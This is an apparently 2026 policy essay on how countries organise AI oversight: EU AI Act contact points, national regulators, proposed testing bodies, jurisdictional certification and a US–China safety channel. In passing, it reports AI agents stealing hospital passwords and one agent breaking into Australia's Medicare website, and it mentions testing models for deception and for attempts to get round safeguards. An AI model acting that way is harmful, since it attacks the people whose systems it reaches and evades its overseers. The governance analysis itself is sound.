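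An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 sets deadlines to speed up data protection enforcement. Authorities will have 12 months to resolve simple cross-border cases and 15 months for complex ones, with extensions possible, according to Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement*. They will also be able to close a complaint early if the company has already stopped breaking the law, though the person who complained can object. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* adds that the regulation makes national procedures more alike, because their differences had made the one-stop shop less effective.

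The deadlines apply only to cases opened after 2 April 2027, so they won't help people whose complaints are already waiting. They also don't give authorities more staff, so an office that receives 12 cases a week and can handle 10 will still fall behind. It may meet its deadlines by investigating less thoroughly or by leaving the older cases until last.

An AI body would need different deadlines for different tasks. It might have an hour to acknowledge a warning, a day to decide whether to suspend a service, and a year to decide on a fine. If one case file had to cover all three, legal arguments about the fine could delay the decision on suspension.

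A deadline is more useful if somebody else can act when the responsible authority misses it, as the GDPR allows. In July 2023, Norway's data protection authority decided that it couldn't wait for Ireland's regulator and banned Meta from using certain personal data for targeted advertising in Norway. The ban could last only three months, so Norway took the matter to the European Data Protection Board. In October, the Board told Ireland's regulator to impose a permanent ban within two weeks, covering every country that applies the GDPR.

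Norway's authority acted under a rule that allows such bans only in urgent cases and only on its own territory. A similar rule for AI could let a country suspend a foreign model at home if the developer's national body hadn't replied within, say, 48 hours. The suspension would end after a few weeks unless other countries agreed to extend it. This would make a slow body less dangerous. But a government could misuse the rule to keep out a competitor's product, so the developer would need a quick way to appeal.

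Inside a country, another agency could be the fallback. For example, if the AI body didn't respond to a warning about hospital software by the deadline, the health regulator could take over. The rules would have to specify exactly when responsibility shifted, or the agencies might wait for each other or give the developer contradictory orders.

The body's budget also has to rise with its workload. In the earlier example, the body received 9.9 cases a week and could handle 10, and each case took ten weeks on average. If it could handle 11, the average would fall to less than a week. For an office near its limit, a few extra staff can therefore save far more time than a new procedure, and a small budget cut can cause long delays.

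Ireland's authority depends on an annual grant from the government. The fines it collects go to the state, so a year with many large cases brings it no extra money. The European Commission pays for its supervision of the largest online platforms by charging them a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. A government could charge frontier developers a similar fee and raise it as they released more models. It would be safer for the legislature to set the fee than for the body to negotiate it with the companies, which might expect lenient treatment in return.

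Some messages don't need to go through the national body. If an engineer at Britain's AI institute wants to know how Singapore's institute ran a test, asking two national bodies for permission would only slow the work down. The same is true when hospital security teams need to exchange technical details during an attack. The teams could talk directly and send the national body a copy of their messages, so that it could still notice a pattern across several incidents.

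Requests that force somebody to do something need more control. A foreign agency that wants a model's weights, users' private messages or the suspension of a service could be acting for political or commercial reasons. A possible compromise, based on the EU's rules on electronic evidence, is to send the request straight to the company and give the national body a short time to object. For model weights, however, the body should probably have to approve the request first, because telling the recipient to delete its copy can't undo the harm.

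Countries that trust each other can also give some of the work to a shared authority. The EU did this in its AI Act, under which only the European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Member states don't have to wait for the country that hosts a developer, but they all depend on the Commission having enough staff.

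## What has happened where governments tried to name one AI body?

The European Union has come closest to testing the single-body proposal. Its AI Act required each of the 27 member states to name one contact point for AI by the same date, and most missed the deadline.

### What the EU asked for

Under the Act, each state needs at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market, and can demand documents and source code, order corrections and impose fines. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The European Commission's *Article 70*, an online copy of the rule as amended in July 2026, allows a state to have several authorities of each kind, but the state must choose one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. The deadline was 2 August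 2025.

The EU wanted to make national administrations more efficient and to give the public, other member states and Brussels one point of contact, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. This is an argument about speed, and the recital contains no claim that a contact point will make governments more willing to cooperate.

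A contact point's job is modest. Germany's collects the names and email addresses of the country's AI authorities and sends them to the Commission. It also handles information from other states and files any reports that the authorities don't file themselves, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. Other governments can write to a published email address. Article 70 requires authorities to keep enough experts "permanently available" but sets no time limit for answering a message. An office that read its email once a day, as Services Australia did, would probably comply.

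Each state also sends one representative to the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities work together. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) explains that this representative must be a single contact for the Board and have the power to help coordinate the state's national authorities. A state can therefore have two "single" contacts, and the one with the power to coordinate isn't necessarily the one that Article 70 created.

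### Who met the deadline?

| When | Progress among the 27 states |
|---|---|
| July 2025, a week before the deadline | 6 had submitted a national law, and plans for 14 were public |
| September 2025 | 7 had a contact point on the Commission's list |
| March 2026 | 8 had a contact point on the list |
| June 2026 | 9 had named both kinds of authority |
| November 2026 | 11 had made final decisions |

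The July 2025 figures come from Pinto, who notes that two of the 14 plans were unofficial. Kroet's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* gives the September count, and Marcelin gives the March count. The June figure comes from a Future of Life Institute tracker. The last figure is the number of governments left after subtracting the 16 reported as late in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The site, a Russian regional outlet relaying a Politico report, says that six of the 16 had chosen no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions.

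These counts measure different things, and they conflict. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed contact points for eight states in spring 2026, three of them awaiting a final national decision. Only five of those eight states were among the nine in the June tracker. The tracker's other four, Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, were blank in the Commission's list.

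Hungary is also one of the six states that had supposedly chosen nobody by November 2026, although a government decree had named its minister for enterprise development the year before. In Denmark, a law naming the Agency for Digital Government took effect on the day of the deadline. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country still had no national supervisor. Perhaps the law covered only some of the Act's rules. Whatever the explanation, an official in Tokyo would struggle to find the right person in Copenhagen, which is the problem a contact point should solve.

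*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, takes its figure from the Commission's first list of the authorities that member states had notified. The number is so high because the regulators of medical devices, lifts, toys and many other products keep their role when those products contain AI. Governments had many regulators to choose from, but they took a long time to choose one to lead.

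Part of the reason is legal. The contact point has to be a market surveillance authority, which needs powers to inspect and fine, and in many countries only parliament can grant those. In effect, a country couldn't publish a contact address until it had done the harder work of choosing a regulator. Germany had a draft before its 2025 election, but the new cabinet didn't adopt a bill until February 2026. The law took effect on 29 July, almost a year late, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). Poland's lower house passed its bill in June 2026, but the upper house still had to approve it. Ireland was quicker because it used a statutory instrument, which a minister can sign without parliament passing a new law.

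States also risked little by being late. The Commission can start infringement proceedings, which may end in court, but in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to do so. By then the EU had postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Enforcing those rules will be much of the national authorities' work, so a finance minister could reasonably have asked why the new staff had to start so soon.

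Similar delays have happened with other EU laws. The Digital Services Act required each state to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024. *European Commission sends letter of formal notice to six member states* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against six states that April. Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator, and the other three had not given theirs the powers it needed. Agence Europe reports that the Commission also pursued 18 states for failing to name an authority under the Data Governance Act, a law about sharing data. The delays over AI are therefore probably due more to how member states set up any new office than to special reluctance about AI.

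### Who got the job?

The states that have chosen, or published a plan, have made very different choices.

| Country | Single point of contact | Who supervises AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications | The same office |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | The same agency |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Mainly the same agency |
| Finland | Transport and Communications Agency | Several existing regulators, including those for energy and medicines |
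| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, until a National AI Office takes over | 15 existing bodies |
| Netherlands (proposed) | Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Ten existing regulators, two of which share the coordination |

Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, already regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, and has experience enforcing technical rules against large companies. Under the new law it is both the main market surveillance authority and the notifying authority, which makes it roughly a lead regulator for the uses of AI that remain under national control. The drawback is that its managers must divide their attention between AI and other responsibilities, such as electricity grids.

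Italy's choice of a cybersecurity agency suits the incidents of 2026 well, because such an agency should quickly recognise an attack by AI agents and is used to working with secret information. It is a less obvious place to complain that a company's hiring software rejects older applicants.

Ireland spread the work among 15 bodies, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the media regulator and the Health and Safety Authority. Each knows its own field, but if a bank's chatbot gave customers false information about loans and leaked their data, at least three of them might have an interest in the case. A National AI Office, due by 2 August 2026, would coordinate the 15 bodies. Until it takes over, other countries deal with a minister whose department also promotes investment in Ireland, which is awkward because Article 70 requires authorities to act independently.

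Most states have preferred existing institutions. In the 14 arrangements that Pinto examined, few authorities were usually responsible for approving testing bodies, while several shared market surveillance. Poland is an exception and plans to create a new Commission on Development and Safety of AI. Spain created a specialist AI agency in 2023, two years before the deadline, but in June 2026 it was still working on the law that would complete its arrangements.

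### What Brussels kept for itself

The EU made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising the most capable models, rather than leaving them to 27 national authorities. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must deal with the risk of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

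The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect in July 2026. Under these amendments, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, but a national authority supervises a hospital scheduling tool that another company builds on the same OpenAI model.

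The Omnibus also changed the timetable. Most rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent starts on 2 December 2026.

For frontier AI, the EU has gone further than the single-body proposal and created one body for 27 countries. If AI agents running on an American model were stealing passwords from European hospitals, the AI Office could question the developer directly, without going through any national government. It has begun to use this power. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the AI Office can't take an Austrian hospital's network offline. It would need an Austrian counterpart to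 do that, and Austria was one of the states that hadn't named one.

The office is also small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Sixty outside experts support it through a scientific panel, and they can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models. These should help the office hear about problems sooner, but they also give its staff more reports to read.

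### Should one agency regulate AI, or several?

A government that has chosen a contact point still has to choose who makes the decisions. The main reasons for giving those decisions to one agency are that everyone knows who is responsible and that people who understand AI are scarce.

Suppose a country can hire 30 specialists. If the work were split among 15 regulators, as it is in Ireland, each would get two. No regulator could keep a specialist on duty around the clock, since that takes at least five people. A regulator that lost one specialist to a better-paid job would also lose half its expertise. Thirty people in one agency could cover nights and still test models during the day. The regulators could borrow specialists from each other, but somebody would have to decide who got them first.

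The best reason for having several regulators is sector knowledge. A medicines regulator knows what happens to a patient when a scan is misread, and a central bank knows how a lending error spreads. A sole AI regulator would have to hire doctors, bankers and railway engineers, or keep asking the agencies that employ them. The AI Act makes a small allowance for this. A national AI authority that wants to give advice on a system also covered by other EU laws should, where appropriate, consult the authorities responsible for those laws.

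A single agency may also grow too close to the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. There are only a few frontier developers, so its staff would constantly meet the same people and might hope to work for them later. Banks and hospitals can capture sector regulators too, but a company would find it harder to win over 15 regulators than one. If a hostile minister cut the only agency's budget, or hackers broke into it, no other agency would be ready to take over.

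Whether a single agency makes sense depends largely on what it has to judge. A frontier model is the same model whether a bank or a hospital uses it, so it makes little sense for every sector regulator to test its ability to hack. Whether a hospital should rely on it to read scans is mostly a medical question. The EU roughly follows this distinction in dividing work between the AI Office and national authorities. The distinction is harder to apply to incidents, which may involve both the model and its use, as when a fault in a model first shows up in a hospital.

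### Britain has skill without power

Britain has the strongest technical institute and no AI regulator. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in their fields, while the AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a column in Mint. Some of its staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute can't order companies to do anything, and they give it their models voluntarily.

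In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The government's update on AI policy, published a week earlier, listed no bill on frontier AI. The committee was concerned with severe risks to human rights. A regulator that addressed them would have to cover everyday uses of AI as well as the most capable models, which is a much larger job than the institute does now.

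The columnist in Mint suggests giving the institute more power, because a government tester has no commercial interest in the result and could pass its findings straight to enforcement. The risk is that a company that now shares a model early and talks openly about its weaknesses might send lawyers instead if the institute could fine it. Parliament could require companies to provide access, but it couldn't easily make them speak frankly. Britain could instead keep the institute as a tester and give the enforcement powers to a separate regulator, as Australia plans to do.

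### The United States has several bodies

CAISI, the US federal testing centre, has far less money than its British counterpart and depends on companies' cooperation. Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California's SB 53 normally gives them 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company could therefore have to report the same incident to two state governments on different timetables, and neither government represents the United States abroad.

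In July 2026, Hassabis published the details of his proposed testing body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a private organisation under federal supervision, like FINRA, which regulates brokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding so that it could pay for expert staff and enough computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board.

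The body would work as follows.

1. It sets benchmarks, and any model that scores above a threshold counts as a frontier model, whether it is American or foreign, open or closed. Weaker models are exempt.
2. Developers give it their frontier models up to 30 days before release. At first they do this voluntarily.
3. It tests the models for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
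4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Developers would also have to help fix serious faults found after release. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. At least within America, this would partly address the worry that no company can slow down alone.

Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

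Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block a model's release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The two plans differ most in the early years. A company could ignore a bad result under Hassabis's plan until the tests became compulsory, whereas Amodei's agency would have to make binding decisions before anyone knew how reliable its tests were.

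The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises several problems with the Hassabis plan. Companies would pay the people who judge them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA reduces this problem by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. The body would also hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. And the science of testing is unsettled, so a pass might not mean much.

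The article suggests that people who take no money from AI companies should define what counts as safe, and that the companies should pay only for shared testing equipment. This split would make the body more independent, but it would also replace one organisation with several and bring back some of the coordination that a single body is supposed to avoid.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why China would heed such a body. The body could keep a Chinese developer from selling its model in the United States, but would struggle to stop Americans from downloading an open model the developer had already published elsewhere.

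In October 2026, Trump added another office, the "Super Intelligence Force", and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head it, Gizmodo reported. An official close to the president can call agencies together and set them deadlines, which is a coordinating body's most useful function. Clayton can also see secret intelligence that CAISI's engineers may not. But a foreign hospital or company might hesitate to send details of its weaknesses to the head of American intelligence, and an office that depends on the president's attention could lose its influence quickly.

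A foreign government with an urgent question about an American model could therefore contact CAISI, Clayton's office or the developer. If Hassabis gets his way, it could also contact the standards body.

### China, Japan, South Korea and India

None of these four governments has put all AI regulation in one agency. China comes closest to having a lead regulator in the Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content. It has issued rules on generative AI, chatbots that imitate people and the labelling of AI-generated content, usually jointly with other departments. Seven departments signed the 2023 measures on generative AI. The foreign ministry has a large role abroad and announced the signing of the agreement for the World AI Cooperation Organization.

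Japan's 2025 law on AI put the prime minister in charge of a headquarters that includes all the ministers. The law mainly promotes AI and creates no regulator that can punish companies. The economy ministry publishes voluntary guidelines for business. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives most of the work to the science ministry. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a coordinating group drawn from several ministries, with technical advice from an AI safety institute. They leave enforcement with existing regulators.

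Japan and India have chosen arrangements close to a coordinating body. A prime minister can settle a dispute between ministries faster than any agency can, if someone gets the question to the prime minister in time. When a warning arrives in the middle of the night, that ability matters less than whether lower-level staff have permission to act.

### What 24 countries have in place

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a broader comparison by a team led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). The team assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI, using public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. It grouped the questions into 22 topics and graded each country S, A, B, C or D on each topic, with S the highest. The team treats an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

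| Topic | Countries with an S or an A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring AI risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Coordinating agencies and regulating AI | More than half |
| Staff, money and rules for the government's own AI governance | 7 |
| Warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
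| Controlling how companies deploy AI | 5 |

"More than half" means at least 13 countries. Therefore, at least six of the countries with stable arrangements for coordination have none for warning other countries, and at least seven have none for incident reporting. A government can evidently set up a coordinator and a regulator without giving them a way to learn about incidents at home or warn other countries about them.

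But the gap partly reflects the grading, because an A is harder to earn on some topics than others. For coordination, a country needs a coordinating body, a regulator with legal powers and some published output, such as guidance. For incident reporting, it needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of handling a real AI incident since 2024. For cross-border warnings, it must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and must also have an agreement to share information on AI risks or have issued a joint warning or guidance. A country that has never joined such an exercise would get a B at best, even if it exchanged warnings every week.

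Rules also count only if they mention AI. A law that makes hospitals report every serious hack would cover an attack by AI agents, but it wouldn't improve the country's grade. Secret arrangements between intelligence services don't count either, and the team says it may have missed some public arrangements. So more than six countries may in practice learn of an AI incident through official reports.

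The grades show little about how well anything works. None of the questions covers how long an agency takes to answer a message, so the assessment can't show whether coordinated countries respond faster. France, Germany and Italy get credit for EU rules that apply to them directly. Germany's own law had been in force for only a month when the team stopped collecting evidence on 31 August.

Most of the writing team works for Chinese institutions, and Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba and Baidu contributed to the report. Uuk notes that Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at Cambridge, also chairs the EU's scientific panel. Both leaders therefore have ties to governments or institutions whose arrangements they were assessing. The criteria are published, however, so anyone can check a grade against the documents.

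The sample leans towards countries that are likely to do well. The team chose countries partly because they publish enough information to assess, and 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which scored better overall. The team warns against applying the results to other countries, but arrangements for reporting incidents and warning neighbours are probably even rarer elsewhere.

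## Would national bodies make a race less likely?

A national AI body gives rival countries an office to contact, but designating one doesn't change what a government wants, prove that the country is being careful, or reduce the advantage of rushing.

The body could still affect the race through its work. Its reports could persuade a rival that the country is being careful, and its legal powers could make the government's promises harder to break. Other countries could also inspect the body and close their markets if it failed, so neglecting safety would cost the country money.

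### Information that a rival would believe

Suppose China thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States is being careful, and will be careful too only if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. An American AI body then announces that American developers have tested all their new models and held back those that failed. If the United States is being careful, there is a 90% chance that the body will say this. If it isn't, the chance is still 30%, because companies may have deceived the body or the White House may have pressured it.

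The chance of a true announcement is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, and of a false one 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. Two thirds of announcements would be true, so China should raise its estimate from 40% to 67% and hold back. If the chance of false reassurance were above 60%, the announcement would no longer be enough for China to hold back.

A rival therefore needs to know whether the body would admit bad news. An office close to a country's leader can commit the government but may be less willing to embarrass it. Jay Clayton's new office in Washington answers to the president. Logogram points out that China's Cyberspace Administration is both a state body and an organ of the Communist Party.

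A national body would do best to report on precautions and say little about capabilities, because learning that a rival is close behind can make a race more dangerous. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, though, even perfect information about the rival's precautions would not help.

### Promises that outlast a change of mind

A president can drop a promise overnight. If a law requires a regulator to test every frontier model, the government has to change the law or openly ignore it, and either would give other countries some warning. Countries that had been careful because of the promise would have time to react, so they would risk less by trusting the promise.

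Cooperation that depends on executive decisions is more fragile. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind and good relations with the companies, but it still needed the American government's permission to get early access.

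A regulator could also turn companies' promises into duties. On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, announced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this, and the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Each of the six governments could write these promises into national law and have a regulator enforce them. That would bind the companies in those six countries, but the American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and neither have Google and Meta.

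### Checking the regulator instead of the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for penalising neglect of safety, called jurisdictional certification. Countries would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and set up an International AI Organization to check whether each country's regulator met them. The organisation would certify countries but would not inspect individual companies or AI projects.

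The other members would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI. If a German firm built a hospital scanner around a model from such a country, it couldn't sell the scanner in any member's market. Members could also refuse to export AI chips to the uncertified country. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries might have to apply these bans to keep their own certificates, which would discourage members from quietly continuing to trade.

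In an uncertified country, careful companies would lose their customers just as careless companies would. This seems unfair, but it gives careful companies a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator. A 2-point penalty for rushing alone was enough to turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and lost exports might have the same effect.

Inspecting regulators is also less work than inspecting every developer, and it exposes fewer secrets. Inspectors would mostly look at laws, staffing and case files. They would still need to examine a few real cases, because a regulator can have good rules without applying them.

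### How aviation does it

International aviation has worked similarly for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards, and since 1999 it has audited how well each country supervises its own airlines. The auditors check whether a country has proper aviation laws, enough trained inspectors, and a system for licensing airlines and fixing faults. They can't ground a plane, but they publish a warning when they find a serious gap.

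The United States penalizes countries that don't meet the same standards. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner crashed near New York, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating foreign aviation authorities. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own names.

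| Country | Failed the American rating | Passed again | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | More than 9 years |

Thailand's case suggests the size of the penalty matters. Its national airline had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the rating, so the country had little to lose there. The UN agency had also issued a public warning about Thailand in June 2015. Japan and South Korea, which mattered much more to Thai airlines, had already begun to block new flights, and Thailand got the warning lifted in just over two years. The comparison is imperfect because the two assessors didn't ask exactly the same questions and the pandemic delayed later work. It is also hard to tell how much the ratings have improved safety, since flying has become safer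 almost everywhere.

A country's airlines can profit when it gives another country a bad rating. While a bad rating stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States, American airlines could still add routes to Mexico. A country that rated foreign AI regulators would likewise be suspected of self-interest if its own companies gained customers whenever a foreign regulator got a bad rating. This is a good reason to have an international organisation do the rating.

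### Could this bind the United States or China?

Other countries can stop trusting the FAA's judgement, though none can do to it what it did to Mexico's authority. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, China grounded the plane, and many other countries followed before the FAA grounded it two days later. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020. Europe's regulator held its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on it again until January 2023. The United States kept its good standing, but one of its largest exporters lost a lot of business.

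A group of countries could treat American AI models in the same way. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose something like this in an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU states to open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system, and try to agree on red lines in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

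Together, these economies are roughly as large as the American one, so a company would be reluctant to give them up. Suppose a developer makes $6 billion a year in those markets, and following their rules would cost it $2 billion. It should comply if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the countries would really shut it out.

That chance may be small. The countries would be depriving their own hospitals and businesses of some of the best models, whereas airlines that couldn't fly the 737 MAX could still use Airbus planes. Washington could also threaten tariffs in return. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) name fear of an American backlash as one reason the EU has moved away from safety towards competitiveness. They add that worries about losing access to frontier technology have made middle powers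 less keen on strict rules.

Conditional access could still change how American companies behave, even if the American government's position stayed the same. A company that had tested a model thoroughly for Europe and India would have little reason to sell an untested version at home. However, a rule about sales only applies to models that a company wants to sell. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website was running on an internal model that OpenAI was still testing. Jurisdictional certification could cover such models, because it depends on whether the developer's home regulator supervises development as well as sales. But the American government would have to create such a regulator and let foreigners inspect it.

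China would be harder to bind. Many Chinese developers publish their models openly, so there is often no sale to block. An import ban would have to apply to goods, and a customs officer can't tell whether Chinese AI helped to design a washing machine. Banning all suspect goods would mean a trade war with the world's largest exporter, and China might reasonably doubt that anyone would start one. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods. Certification would require less than that, which makes it somewhat more acceptable, but China would probably still refuse it while few of its AI exports are at risk.

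Trager and colleagues limit their plan to civilian AI. A secret military project has no customers, so the threat of losing market access can't deter a government that wants AI mainly to win wars. Certification therefore looks better suited to preventing countries from attracting developers with loose rules than to stopping a race between the two leading powers.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

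The United States and China have started with something much smaller. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

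Neither government seems to have said publicly which office would answer an urgent message. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has done much of the talking for the United States, but his department doesn't test AI models. Before the September agreement, Logogram suggested two offices in each country. The State Department would lead for the United States because it already runs the American end of a channel for reducing nuclear risks, and CAISI would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews AI models before release.

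Logogram's pairs would complicate the single-body proposal because they combine diplomats, who know how to talk to a rival, with engineers, who know what the message means. A country could still name one of the two as its official contact, provided the other had someone on duty at the same time.

A named office doesn't guarantee an answer. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and China left it unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. Logogram therefore recommends that civilian agencies run the AI channel and use it regularly for routine messages. The channel would cover only shared dangers, such as malfunctions and thefts by criminals, and leave out accusations against either government.

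By 21 November, it was still unclear whether the exchange promised for November had taken place. In a speech that month, Bessent said the United States had established the dialogue and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Russian state outlet also reports that the two countries were still establishing the channel for incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

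Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced afterwards that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply. Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these reports mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The exchange took place on time if the leaders' own conversation counts, but there is no public sign that the engineers and duty officers who would use the channel have met.

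The talks have at least survived some friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, but the leaders still discussed AI. A dispute over Taiwan would be a much harder test.

A working channel between national bodies could stop one country from mistaking another's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. That would make the race less likely to end in conflict, but it wouldn't reduce the reward for winning.

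### What would national bodies connect to?

The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 points towards a central institution. News reports differ on the number of signatories, partly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. If each added one leader, the total would be 31 leaders from 29 countries and the Commission.

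Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leaders behind the call asked countries to share reports of serious incidents, which somebody in each country would have to collect, but didn't ask them to name a national body. The leaders held an online follow-up meeting in October. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot for sharing incident reports securely. These countries would study near misses as well as accidents, as aviation authorities do.

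Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the call has the wrong goal. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants Europe and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. His plan depends more on strong national authorities than on an international institution, but it also needs an American government willing to prosecute American companies.

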